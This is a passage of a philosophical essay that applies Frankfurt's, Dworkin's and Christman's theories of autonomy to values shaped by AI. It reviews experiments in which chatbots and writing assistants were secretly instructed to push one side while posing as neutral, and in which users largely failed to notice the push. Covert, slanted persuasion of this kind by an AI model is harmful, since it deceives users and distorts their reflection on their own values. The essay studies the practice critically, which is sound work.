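The dispute, which Aylsworth reviews, was about persuasive advertising. Such an advertisement might make people want a drink by associating it with youth, without telling them anything about the drink. Robert Arrington defended the practice in 1982, relying on the idea of identification that Frankfurt and Dworkin share. He argued that if an advertisement makes someone want a Coca-Cola and she approves of wanting one, the desire is autonomous. He said he fully accepted most of the desires advertising gave him, citing as evidence that he often bought the same products again without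 regret. He also denied that advertisers control their customers, because they don't bring about everything a purchase requires. They can't make people thirsty, for instance.

Roger Crisp used the same theory in 1987 to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A desire that an advertiser creates through such manipulation will conflict with that second-order desire, even if the customer approves of wanting the drink. And if the advertisement works through her unconscious wish to be young, she can't weigh that wish when she decides what to buy. Crisp also imagined an evil genius who makes a man dance a jig by exploiting a desire the man already has. The genius clearly controls the man, even though he did not create every condition for the dance.

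Crisp seems right about control, but his main argument makes the verdict depend on what the customer wants. Someone who didn't mind being manipulated would have no second-order desire that the advertisement could violate. An advertiser could therefore avoid this part of the argument by persuading people not to mind. Dworkin's second condition is meant to cover such a case, but neither Arrington nor Crisp made much use of it.

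In 1989, Richard Lippke argued that advertising sells people a consumer way of life as a whole, so we should expect them to approve of their individual desires when they reflect on them. Aylsworth points out that their reflection would then lack procedural independence. Of the arguments in this debate, Lippke's bears most directly on pervasive AI influence because it concerns how many messages together affect the standards people use when they reflect.

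However, it may prove too much. When Andrew Sneddon argued in 2001 that advertising narrows people's sense of how they could live, Anne Cunningham replied that accepting almost any ideology, including Catholicism, would then undermine autonomy. Aylsworth thinks this is unfair to Sneddon, because the question is whether a person came to the ideology autonomously. That seems right, but we still need to know which influences subvert reflection.

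Other critics of advertising did propose a principle. Robert Noggle traced alien desires to what he called discordant quasi-beliefs. These work like beliefs, but a person can't find them by introspection, wouldn't assert them, and holds real beliefs that contradict them. Someone might buy a drink as if it would make her young while knowing perfectly well that it won't. Shlomo Sher held that marketing is manipulative when the marketer intends to undermine people's normal decision-making through deception or by exploiting a weakness. Both proposals help to explain why subliminal influence belongs on Dworkin's list. (The most famous example of it, a hidden message that supposedly sold popcorn and soda to New Jersey cinema-goers, was a hoax.)

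Aylsworth argues that principles like these condemn too much, and compares two social media users. Maya's sites exploit her unconscious fears to sell her things she doesn't need. Ricardo has told his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of viewpoints, but he keeps returning to a few partisan outlets. The site shows him adverts that subtly suggest reading more widely will make him sexier. He starts to read more widely and believes this is because he enjoys it. Both sites bypass their users' reason, but Ricardo might well accept what his site did if he found out.

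Aylsworth therefore adopts Christman's historical theory, on which it matters whether a person would accept the process that produced her desire. He concludes that most persuasive advertising still violates people's autonomy, since few would agree to be manipulated for someone else's profit, but that some manipulation is compatible with autonomy. He allows that Ricardo might reject the method, and that if he did, his new desire would be alien to him.

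The cases of Ricardo and Samantha are less of a problem for Dworkin than for Noggle or Sher. Ricardo had decided that he wanted to read more widely before the site influenced him, and Samantha wanted to quit before she saw the hypnotist. The site and the hypnotist each changed a first-order desire to fit a value the person already held. Dworkin requires that others not subvert the reflection by which people identify with their desires, and neither the site nor the hypnotist did. So bypassing reason doesn't always violate procedural independence.

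An influence can also subvert a person's reflection without bypassing her reasoning. The chatbot gave the woman reasons, and all of them may have been true and relevant to her decision. If it subverted her reflection, it did so by presenting them in misleading proportions. A principle that covers her case has to count distorting a person's reasoning as a violation, as well as bypassing it.

### The test for AI-shaped values

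Dworkin's contrast between subverting and improving suggests a criterion, though he didn't state it in these words. An influence subverts a person's reflection on a value if it makes her worse at noticing, understanding or weighing the considerations that bear on it. On this reading, an AI-shaped value is a person's own if:

- she has reflected on it and identifies with it; and
- no outside influence subverted that reflection in a way that made a difference to the result.

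She must also still be able to reflect on her values and try to change them, which is a separate check on her competence. If she has lost that ability, the problem is with her autonomy as a whole, not with a single value.

Dworkin's test concerns how an influence affects the process of identification, so a slant that a developer introduced by accident can subvert reflection as much as a deliberate one. Sher's definition of manipulative marketing, by contrast, requires intent. The difference matters because it is often unclear whether anybody intended what an AI system does.

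The woman may have reflected better after talking to the chatbot than she would have alone, but worse than she would have after a more balanced conversation. Since the doubt is about the chatbot's slant, we should compare her reflection with what it would have been without that slant. A biased friend could mislead her in the same way, but she probably knows what her friend is like and can allow for it. If she noticed that the chatbot dwelt on her career and allowed for that, it didn't subvert her reflection either.

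Even so, the test may not give a definite answer. Suppose she would have kept the relationship first after a more even conversation. The four paragraphs about her ambition may have corrected her view if she had been neglecting that ambition for years, but they probably distorted her view if she had been giving it due weight. To decide which happened, we need some idea of how much the career matters to her, which is partly what we were trying to find out. Her past choices and what she said before the conversation would be some evidence.

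For Dworkin, unlike Frankfurt, if the slant distorted her reflection and so changed her ranking, the ranking was not her own when she signed, however satisfied she was with it. Suppose that a month later she reads the record, notices the slant, thinks the decision through again with the neglected considerations in view, and still puts her career first. Frankfurt could say that the ranking was hers all along, while Dworkin could say that it became hers only when she thought it through again.

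## Christman: what reflection on a value's history would show

Dworkin needed a way to distinguish influences that subvert a person's reflection from those that improve it, but he never gave one. In Christman's theory, the person herself settles much of the question. Whether the woman's new ranking is her own depends on how she would react to it if she understood how the conversation with the chatbot had produced it.

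### From resisting a process to rejecting a value

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, asked when the values we find ourselves with deserve the importance that moral and political theories give them. In his original account, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

- she did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
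- her lack of resistance did not (or would not) depend on factors that inhibit self-reflection, such as hypnosis; and
- her reflection on the process is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs contain no glaring contradictions and that her preferences be transitive. If she ranks her career above her relationship, and her relationship above living near her family, she must also rank her career above living near her family. Christman rejected the stronger requirement that she have good reasons for wanting what she wants, because it would separate autonomy from the judgements that real people make.

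Christman also argued against Dworkin's approach of listing forbidden influences. He thought that for any process a theorist might list, he could imagine someone who autonomously wanted to form her choices that way. Samantha, the smoker who asks a hypnotist to help her quit, is a realistic example.

The woman with the job offer didn't resist the change in her ranking, but she wasn't noticing it either. On Christman's 1991 account, whether the ranking is hers therefore depends on what she would have done if she had noticed, while reading, that the chatbot was giving her career four times as much space as her relationship. If she would have stopped and asked for a more balanced answer, she would have been resisting the process, and the ranking isn't hers.

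Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, objected that how a desire developed cannot permanently settle whether it is autonomous. His main example, which Weimer retells, is Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself a heroin addict to experience addiction directly. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the craving, but she can't. Because she never resisted the craving's development, it is still autonomous by the 1991 conditions, even though she is now its victim. Mele proposed also requiring that the person either be able to shed the desire or not rationally judge that she should.

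Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted the rationality condition to cover the present as well as the past. This may not help with Alice, whose thinking about her addiction is rational. Christman later adopted a condition closer to Mele's own proposal, under which people must be able to change the traits they feel deeply alienated from, but not necessarily the traits they accept.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman widened the theory from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. He admitted that a person's view of a desire can differ from her view of how she acquired it. He wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques of his "crotchety old teacher". This is a serious problem for a test based on resisting a process. The woman might think that a chatbot should not slant its answers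 and still be glad it reminded her of her ambition. It would be odd to tell her that the ambition isn't hers because she disapproves of the chatbot.

Christman came to agree that the process and its result need to be considered together. In a later chapter, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he argues that autonomy depends on how a person relates to a trait given its history. Someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and yet accept how she turned out. But learning a trait's history can also turn her against it. Christman imagines a devoted revolutionary who uncovers a suppressed memory of being kidnapped and tortured years ago, which is the only reason for her devotion. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt even while she still believes in it.

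The mature version of the theory is in Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions in full. In simpler words, a person is autonomous relative to a value if:

- she is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value;
- she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
- the next two conditions would hold if she engaged in sustained critical reflection on the value, over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of how it arose;
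- she would not be alienated from it, meaning that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life; and
- no reflection-distorting factors would constrain her reflection.

The conditions about intentions and the capacity to reflect concern competence, and the rest concern authenticity. Unlike in Christman's 1991 account, the person now reacts to the value itself, in light of its history, rather than to the process that produced it. Alice's craving is therefore no longer her own once she wants to be rid of it, whoever caused it. The conditions also now apply only to "basic organizing values and commitments", such as a ranking of career against relationship, and not to desires such as a liking for one brand of coffee. Schnieder (2012), in *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption*, points out that nobody can tell which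 of a person's values are basic without looking at the rest of her life. Christman therefore can't judge a value in isolation, even though he judges values one at a time.

The revision makes history matter less directly. The same value, acquired by the same process, could count as one person's own but not another's, because only the second would mind having acquired it that way. Weimer therefore calls the later theory counterfactual and "historically sensitive", and reserves "historical" for theories on which the past counts directly. The later theory is still historical in the broader sense used above.

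### Alienation as a judgement and a feeling

Christman describes alienation as a combination of judgement and emotional reaction. It involves "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it", a phrase Quante quotes from the 2009 book. Someone alienated from a trait experiences it almost as an outside force. She may still act on it, but with mixed motives, and she wants to change it or at least resist its effects.

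Christman introduced non-alienation to replace identification, an ambiguous term that had also caused trouble for Dworkin. Acknowledging a trait is too weak a condition, because even an addict who hates his craving can acknowledge it. Wholehearted endorsement is too strong, because most people have mixed feelings about much of what they value, and Christman thinks that some ironic acceptance of one's inner tensions may even be healthy. Non-alienation falls between the two. The addict fails the test because he wants to be rid of his craving, but somebody who is undecided about a trait, or indifferent to it, passes without endorsing it.

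Suppose the woman reads the record of her conversation and feels slightly foolish. She can't say she wants her ambition to prevail, but she doesn't want her old priorities back either. The ranking is not yet her own on Frankfurt's test, because she has no higher-order desire for her ambition to prevail, but it is her own on Christman's, because she doesn't repudiate it.

Quante argues that "alienation" is as ambiguous as the term it replaced. Christman sometimes requires that a person not be alienated from a value, and sometimes only that she not be *deeply* alienated from it. Quante takes deep alienation to be a rejection so severe that it undermines a person's ability to function as an agent. If only deep alienation disqualifies a value, many values that people seriously want to lose will pass the test. But if any alienation does, Quante thinks Christman demands as much of people as the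 theories he criticises.

Quante is probably right that the lenient reading counts too many values as a person's own. The strict reading may not be as demanding as Frankfurt's theory, since a value could still count as a person's own if she were indifferent or undecided about it. The wording of the 2009 condition allows a reading in between. A person can feel and judge that a value has no place in an acceptable story of her life, and want to be rid of it, without falling apart. It seems best to count this as alienation, but to treat a value she only mildly regrets as still her own.

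A person's feelings can also conflict with her judgement. Schnieder imagines someone who decides, after careful thought, to give up the values of a conservative upbringing and live as a revolutionary bohemian. She may feel uncomfortable with her new life for a long time. Because alienation requires a judgement as well as a feeling, Christman can say that her discomfort alone doesn't make her new values alien.

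The opposite combination, judgement without feeling, is more worrying when an influence is pleasant. The woman might judge that a slanted answer had left her with a priority she can't defend, but feel no discomfort because the new city is lovely and the job is going well. Strictly speaking, she isn't alienated from her ranking. Schnieder complains that Christman never makes clear how the two components relate or which should take priority. People sometimes reject a comfortable habit on principle, which counts against the possible reply that a judgement with no feeling behind it isn't quite sincere.

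Quante also finds it implausible that someone forfeits autonomy by examining a trait and rejecting it, since in doing so she exercises her autonomy. This seems correct about the person as a whole, but whether a single value is her own is a separate question. The woman's rejection of her ranking could show both that she thinks for herself and that she doesn't accept the ranking as hers.

### Reflection that nobody has carried out

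Christman doesn't require people to actually reflect on how they acquired their values. People acquire most of their commitments without thinking them through, so a theory that required this would count few of anyone's values as their own. Christman also thinks people can weaken their commitments by questioning them. He compares this to a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of a long relationship. Her partner may be badly shaken even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever.

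A reviewer of the 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argued that this makes autonomy too easy. Someone could live "in the deepest dogmatic slumber" and still be fully autonomous, as long as she would accept her commitments if she examined them. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

Christman can answer part of this complaint. He requires a general capacity to reflect, and he says this capacity is not enough if the person would reject her values if she used it. But his account still counts values as autonomous when the person never reflects on them but would approve of them if she did. This seems tolerable for individual values. Many people have never examined their attachment to their home town, and few of us would deny that the attachment is theirs. The reviewer's complaint is stronger against calling a wholly unexamined life autonomous.

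It is harder to know what the imagined reflection would show. Christman conceded in 1993 that "any number of irrelevant and accidental factors" could affect the result. The woman might laugh at the slant if she read the record on the day of a promotion, but resent it if she read it after a lonely weekend. To address this, Christman in 2009 required sustained reflection over a variety of conditions, so that the verdict no longer depends on one mood.

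According to Schnieder, the reflection has to give the same result each time. But then someone who minded only on some days would fail the test, and Christman wanted to include such ambivalent people. Saying that only a settled rejection makes a value alien would fit his aims better. Even a settled reaction can be mistaken. Schnieder notes that a feeling of alienation may persist because a person is struggling to free herself from her upbringing, as the bohemian is.

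Quante asks whose standards the imagined reflection should use. If it uses the person's own, an influence that changed those standards also affects the result. If it uses general assumptions about what people need and want, the result may have little to do with her. Christman wants the person's own standards. He describes reflection as piecemeal, with the person examining one part of herself at a time from the standpoint of the rest.

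This works well enough when an influence has changed only one priority, but less well when the person's standards have also changed or she has no earlier self to compare with the present one. Weimer sees a similar difficulty with psychological twins such as Ann and Beth, because how each would react to her history depends on her present psychology. Christman can reply that the twins would be reacting to different histories, but the dean's team also installed the values Beth would use to judge hers.

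Because the reflection is hypothetical, other people can claim to know how it would turn out. The chatbot's developer may say the woman wouldn't mind the slant, while her partner may say she would be appalled. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this is hard to reconcile with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves. If others can work out the answer without her, it is unclear why they should respect what she says about her values.

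Christman gives a partial answer in the earlier chapter. He accepts a good deal of psychological evidence that people misunderstand themselves. They tend to credit themselves with successes and blame circumstances for failures, and they often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. But he argues that others should let a person speak for herself in public life because her commitments are valid for her only if she can embrace them, not because she is the best expert on her own mind. If we apply this to single values, her informed reaction should count for more than anyone's prediction of it. Predictions are still needed when she hasn't had the chance to react.

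### Presuming autonomy until someone challenges it

Quante responds to these difficulties by giving up the search for a list of conditions that every autonomous person must meet. He proposes a default-and-challenge model, in which people presume one another to be autonomous and examine particular cases only when somebody has sufficient reason for doubt. Philosophers and empirical scientists can identify circumstances that justify a challenge, including failures of upbringing and education, but they need not complete the list before anyone may rely on the presumption. For Quante, the capacity for critical self-evaluation is what matters, whether it leads a person to approve of a trait, reject it or remain neutral. He says that people ultimately recognise one another's autonomy on trust.

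This is close to how people already treat one another. The woman doesn't have to document the origins of her ambition before others respect it, and her partner can't dismiss it just by pointing out that she used a chatbot. He would have to give a specific reason to doubt it, such as the slant in the record.

Once he has raised a challenge, we still need a way to decide whether it succeeds. Quante's emphasis on a general capacity doesn't help much here because the doubt is about one ranking, and Dworkin's 1988 definition didn't help for the same reason. A presumption of autonomy also protects influences that nobody notices, since nobody will challenge them. The presumption seems more useful as a rule about who has to provide evidence than as an account of what makes a value one's own. As a rule of this kind, it is compatible with Christman's test.

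### An adequate description of the history

How the 2009 conditions apply to AI influence depends heavily on two phrases. The first is "adequately described", the standard that the history a person reflects on must meet. In a passage Schnieder quotes, Christman says her account of how she came to have a value need only be "consistent with accepted evidence and known causal consequences". She can be vague about the details, but she can't rely on a story that the known facts contradict. Schnieder adds that she may need other people to check her account, because nobody can rule out forgotten or repressed experiences alone.

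Consistency with the evidence is a low standard, because a description can be true and still leave out what matters. Suppose that all of these are true of the woman's conversation:

- The chatbot mentioned considerations on both sides and left the decision to her.
- It wrote four paragraphs about her career and one about her relationship, and after a more even answer she would have kept the relationship first.
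- Its developer had trained it on users' ratings, and users had given higher ratings to answers that encouraged ambition.

She might be untroubled if she knew only that the chatbot had covered both sides, but annoyed to learn about the four paragraphs and alarmed to learn about the ratings. The verdict could then depend on who wrote the description. The developer would presumably prefer one that makes the chatbot sound neutral. A hostile critic could make almost any influence sound sinister, just as describing falling in love only in terms of hormones makes it sound alarming.

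Christman doesn't say how to choose between such descriptions. One way to complete his standard is to call a description adequate if adding more true and relevant detail would not change the person's settled reaction. An adequate description would normally have to include how the influence worked and how much difference it made. If she would be less indignant about the chatbot on learning that a career-minded friend would also have dwelt on promotion, the description might have to mention that too. The amount of detail needed would then vary from person to person, because people care about different aspects of how they were influenced.

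The standard may be impossible to apply in practice. If nobody kept a record of the conversation, or nobody knows how training affected the chatbot's answers, there may still be a fact about how the woman would react to the full story. But neither she nor anyone else can find out what it is.

### Factors that distort reflection

The other phrase is "reflection-distorting factors". Christman's examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her opportunities to raise questions. If reflection did not have to be free of such factors, a manipulator who also controlled his victim's reflection would bring back the regress that troubled Frankfurt.

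Christman's condition applies to the imagined reflection on a value, whereas Dworkin's procedural independence applies to the reflection by which the person first came to identify with it. For Christman, the slant in the chatbot's answer is therefore part of the history the woman would have to consider. It is a distorting factor only if it would still affect her as she considered that history. This could happen if she asked the same chatbot whether she should mind the slant and got another slanted answer.

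It is unclear how much distortion Christman's condition allows. In the earlier chapter, he describes distorting factors as ones that "guarantee" a particular result. Hypnosis might do that, but a chatbot hardly ever could, so on this strict reading nearly all AI influence would leave reflection intact. But if any bias counted as a distortion, the psychological evidence Christman accepts would imply that everybody's reflection is distorted. He acknowledges that the condition needs refining for this reason.

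Schnieder objects that Christman never supplies the standard he needs. Evil neurosurgeons are easy to recognise, but it is harder to say what separates growing up in a sect from growing up in an established religious community. Schnieder doubts that a theory can draw this distinction while remaining as neutral about good and bad lives as Christman wants to be. So Christman, like Dworkin, fails to draw the line. This does less harm to Christman's theory, though, because when a person's reflection is sound, her own reaction decides the case.

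Christman's 2009 book does usefully limit distorting factors to those "which we know independently distort introspection and inhibit reflection". The woman's partner therefore can't treat her continued preference for her career as proof that something distorted her reflection. He needs separate evidence that the influence makes people worse at noticing, understanding or weighing what they are reflecting on. It also seems reasonable to require that it make them clearly worse than ordinary human biases do, since otherwise nobody's reflection would count.

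### The test for AI-shaped values

Quante notes that Christman put forward his five conditions mainly as sufficient for autonomy. A value could then fail one of them and still be autonomous. But Christman also says that a person is not autonomous relative to aspects of herself that she would repudiate on reflecting on how they came about, so his theory can deliver negative verdicts too. With the ambiguities settled as suggested above, an AI-shaped value is a person's own if:

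- she would not be alienated from it in any settled way if she reflected on it on several occasions, knowing an adequate description of how the AI system helped to produce it; and
- no reflection-distorting factor would affect that reflection.

She would be alienated from the value only if she judged that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, felt constrained by it, and wanted to be rid of it. Christman, like Dworkin, treats her general ability to reflect as a separate matter of competence.

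The best evidence is usually how she actually reacts to a good account of what happened, preferably on more than one day and without the system's help. If that isn't available, her earlier choices and statements may indicate how she would react. Reactions from other people who have learned about a similar influence are weaker evidence, because she may care about different things.

On Christman's theory, the woman's reflection on the record a month after signing is evidence of how she would have reacted at the time. It doesn't make the ranking hers, as it would on Dworkin's theory. If she is annoyed with the chatbot but doesn't want her old priorities back, the ranking was probably her own when she signed. If she is dismayed by the ranking and wants to be rid of it, it probably wasn't, even though she was satisfied with it then. The evidence is imperfect because a month in the new job may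 have changed what she cares about, so it would have been better to show her the record before she signed.

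## Assistants instructed to favour one side

Suppose the woman had asked an assistant supplied by the recruiter, who had instructed it to argue for accepting the job while appearing neutral and never mentioning the instruction. Her case would then be closer to those of the hypnotist and the dean, since somebody wants to change her priorities and hides this from her. But nobody takes over her mind. She reads arguments, most of them reasonable, and she can ignore them. Several research teams have put people in roughly this position to find out how much such an assistant influences them, how much they notice and whether telling them about the instruction helps.

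### Writing with a slanted assistant

The first large experiment of this kind used GPT-3, a language model much weaker than current ones. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, with a hidden instruction to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

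Afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small and come from a single survey question that people answered soon after writing. The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand because they worried that people would then stick to their first answer, so they could compare groups but not measure how each person's opinion changed.

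Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant supported a person's own view, only 10% saw that its suggestions were unbalanced. When it contradicted their view, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its text, and their attitudes shifted too. Another group read the same arguments as a fixed list before writing, and this shifted their attitudes less than the interactive suggestions did.

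In the second experiment, 1,097 people reported their attitudes weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used a slanted assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while the control group didn't move. Most users thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

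Interviews help to explain why people notice so little. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them straight afterwards and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often appeared while the writers were still working out what to say, and they considered whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of forming their own view first. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they did not choose which ideas they saw.

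### Five-minute chats about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used conversations instead of autocomplete. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated the immorality of eight acts from one to nine. One act was a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each act, participants chatted with a chatbot for five minutes. In four chats, it discussed the act and tried to lower ratings above five and raise those below five. In the other four, it talked about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The persuading chatbot's instructions described it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing.

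When the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the chat and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7 two weeks later, though this comparison included only 26 people. Average ratings of acts the chatbot didn't discuss hardly changed.

The immediate shift seems real, but the two-week result is less secure than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues checked for this using undiscussed acts with high initial ratings. Those ratings didn't fall during the session, but they had fallen by the follow-up, so part of the change that remained after two weeks may have had nothing to do with the chatbot. The experiment also had no even-handed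 discussion of the same acts for comparison, and talking a case over might soften people's first reactions whoever they talk to.

The evidence on whether participants noticed the attempt to persuade them is indirect. Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't, because participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the other one. But someone could notice the attempt and still like the chatbot.

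### How far this is evidence about values

An attitude concerns a particular object, such as fracking, and a moral verdict concerns a particular act. Rahman and colleagues point out that values are more abstract and help people resolve conflicts across many situations. Someone can change her mind about fracking because she learned something about groundwater, and still care about the same things as before. Teng and colleagues measured verdicts, despite their paper's title. They also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and those answers changed little and inconsistently. This suggests that the chatbot's influence didn't spread far beyond the question it targeted.

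*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring values. In its first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot, which argued from moral rules with some participants and from the best overall outcome with others. The researchers used participants' verdicts to estimate how strongly they leaned towards each principle. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how far they leaned towards outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

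In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot also seemed to affect opinions on policies it had never discussed, including euthanasia and compulsory military service. People who leaned more towards rules were less in favour of new policies of almost every kind. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect.

This looks more like a change in priorities than a half-point shift on fracking does. Still, the two-week follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may partly have been remembering their earlier verdicts. The link to policies is also less certain than the effect on verdicts, because Lyu and colleagues could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to a leaning towards rules.

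Slanted assistants can therefore change people's attitudes and verdicts, and perhaps the weight they give to general principles for a few weeks. None of these experiments shows that an assistant changed a commitment around which someone organises her life. This matters most for Christman, whose 2009 conditions apply only to basic values and commitments. For all three theories, the experiments give some evidence of how people respond to a hidden slant, but we can only guess whether deeper values would change in the same way.

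### Frankfurt: being fine with it

For Frankfurt, the recruiter's instruction is irrelevant as long as the woman is satisfied with wanting her ambition to prevail.

One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed came close to this kind of satisfaction. Watching the replay, the writer saw a departure from "my original neutral stance" and "was fine with it". The researchers hadn't yet revealed that the assistant was slanted, but on Frankfurt's theory that doesn't count against the answer, because the writer had noticed the change and had no inclination to reverse it.

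The surveys don't supply this sort of evidence. They can show that someone supports standardised testing a little more than before, but not whether she wants that view to guide her. She may have no preference about it, like Frankfurt's wanton. A few more questions would often settle this, so the test would be easy to apply. But it gives odd results as a check on the recruiter, because under it the ranking is more clearly the woman's own the better the assistant is at making her content with it.

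### Dworkin: what a reasonable suggestion can subvert

Dworkin includes manipulation in his list of subversive influences, so the recruiter's assistant ought to be an easy case for him. Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiments with Williams-Ceci, calls the effect of biased autocomplete "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But Dworkin has to say what the assistant subverted, which is hard if its suggestions were reasonable.

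Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence. They concede that the line between the two may blur when someone uses facts selectively, and these assistants did roughly that. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to respond to people who had judged an act harshly by raising motives, situational pressure and whether the harm could be undone. All of these are relevant to how wrong an act is, and a good teacher might raise them too.

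But a good teacher wouldn't pretend to be neutral while favouring one side. Someone who thinks her adviser is neutral can reasonably treat the points it raises as a fair sample. If they all come from one side, she will underestimate how much there is to say for the other, even if she reasons well from what she has read. By the criterion suggested for Dworkin's theory, this subverts her reflection because it makes her worse at weighing the considerations.

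In the standardised-testing experiment, people who read the arguments in a fixed list shifted less than people who met them while writing, which suggests that the arguments may not explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People might adjust their attitude to fit what they have just written, they might infer their attitude from it, or the favoured arguments might come to mind more easily. None of these depends on how good the arguments are, so each would give Dworkin a reason to call the influence subversive.

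Another, more innocent explanation is that people may skim a list but read carefully when they have to decide whether to put a sentence into their own essay. If so, the assistant made them consider the arguments more thoroughly, but only those on one side.

The social media experiment gives another reason to suspect distortion. Its two assistants pushed similar people in opposite directions on the same question. One assistant might have corrected an oversight, but they can't both have brought a person closer to the view she would have reached by weighing everything properly.

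Dworkin's test also requires the subversion to have made a difference. Random assignment can show this for a group, but an average shift of half a point can occur even if many people did not move at all. The average therefore can't show whether the woman would have kept putting her relationship first if she had used a fairer assistant.

### Christman: finding out afterwards

Christman's test depends on how people react when they understand what happened to them. Williams-Ceci's second experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes.

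*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a later experiment in which a more informative disclosure did help. In it, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to conceal that aim. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label stating that they were talking to an AI made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. A third group was also told that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, which position it would argue for and how, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

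It isn't clear why this disclosure worked better than the warnings about autocomplete. The disclosure was more specific, and a reminder stayed on the screen throughout the chat. Williams-Ceci has suggested that a warning may need to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. People may also find it easier to argue with a chatbot than to resist a sentence that appears in the middle of their own essay.

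The timing of the disclosure matters for Christman because telling people in advance is close to his 1991 test of whether they would have resisted if they had been paying attention. Many of the British participants evidently resisted when they knew what the chatbot was doing, and they reported more counterarguing. But the average doesn't show whether half of them resisted completely or all of them resisted a little, and the 1991 test would have different results in those two cases.

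The participants who learned of the bias after writing are the relevant ones for Christman's 2009 test. They kept their new attitudes, but they could have done so for several reasons, so this does not show that they accepted those attitudes.

The users might have thought the arguments were good, whoever had selected them, which is the sort of acceptance Christman has in mind. They might also have regretted the change but been unable to undo it. A survey that asks only for current views can't distinguish people who regret theirs from people who are happy with them. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the users never applied the news of the assistant's bias to themselves. Most denied that the assistant had influenced them, and someone who believes this has little reason to reconsider her view when she learns of the bias. She knows that the assistant was biased, but she doesn't have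 an adequate description of how she came to hold her view.

People can also think worse of a source without giving up what they got from it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in AI advice, and its control participants rated the advice about one point more biased after a debriefing than before it. The British participants who knew the chatbot's aim also found the conversation more manipulative, though they were hardly angry. These are reactions to the process, like Christman's dislike of his old piano teacher, and they don't show whether anyone wanted to be rid of the resulting view.

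These experiments don't show whether people rejected a changed view once they understood how it had arisen. Neither Jakesch and colleagues nor Teng and colleagues report any reactions to a debriefing. Bhat and colleagues debriefed people only after interviewing them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did so at the end of their survey.

The missing data wouldn't be hard to collect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose between keeping a book they had selected and taking a cash bonus, then chose again after learning which products were sponsored. A choice of book isn't a value, but a study of values could copy the procedure. Williams-Ceci and colleagues already had people's attitudes from weeks before the writing task. They could have shown each person her earlier and later answers, explained that the attitudes of people without the assistant hadn't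 shifted on average, and asked which answer she wanted to stand by. Asking again a week later would show whether her reaction was settled.

### When a warning leaves the shift in place

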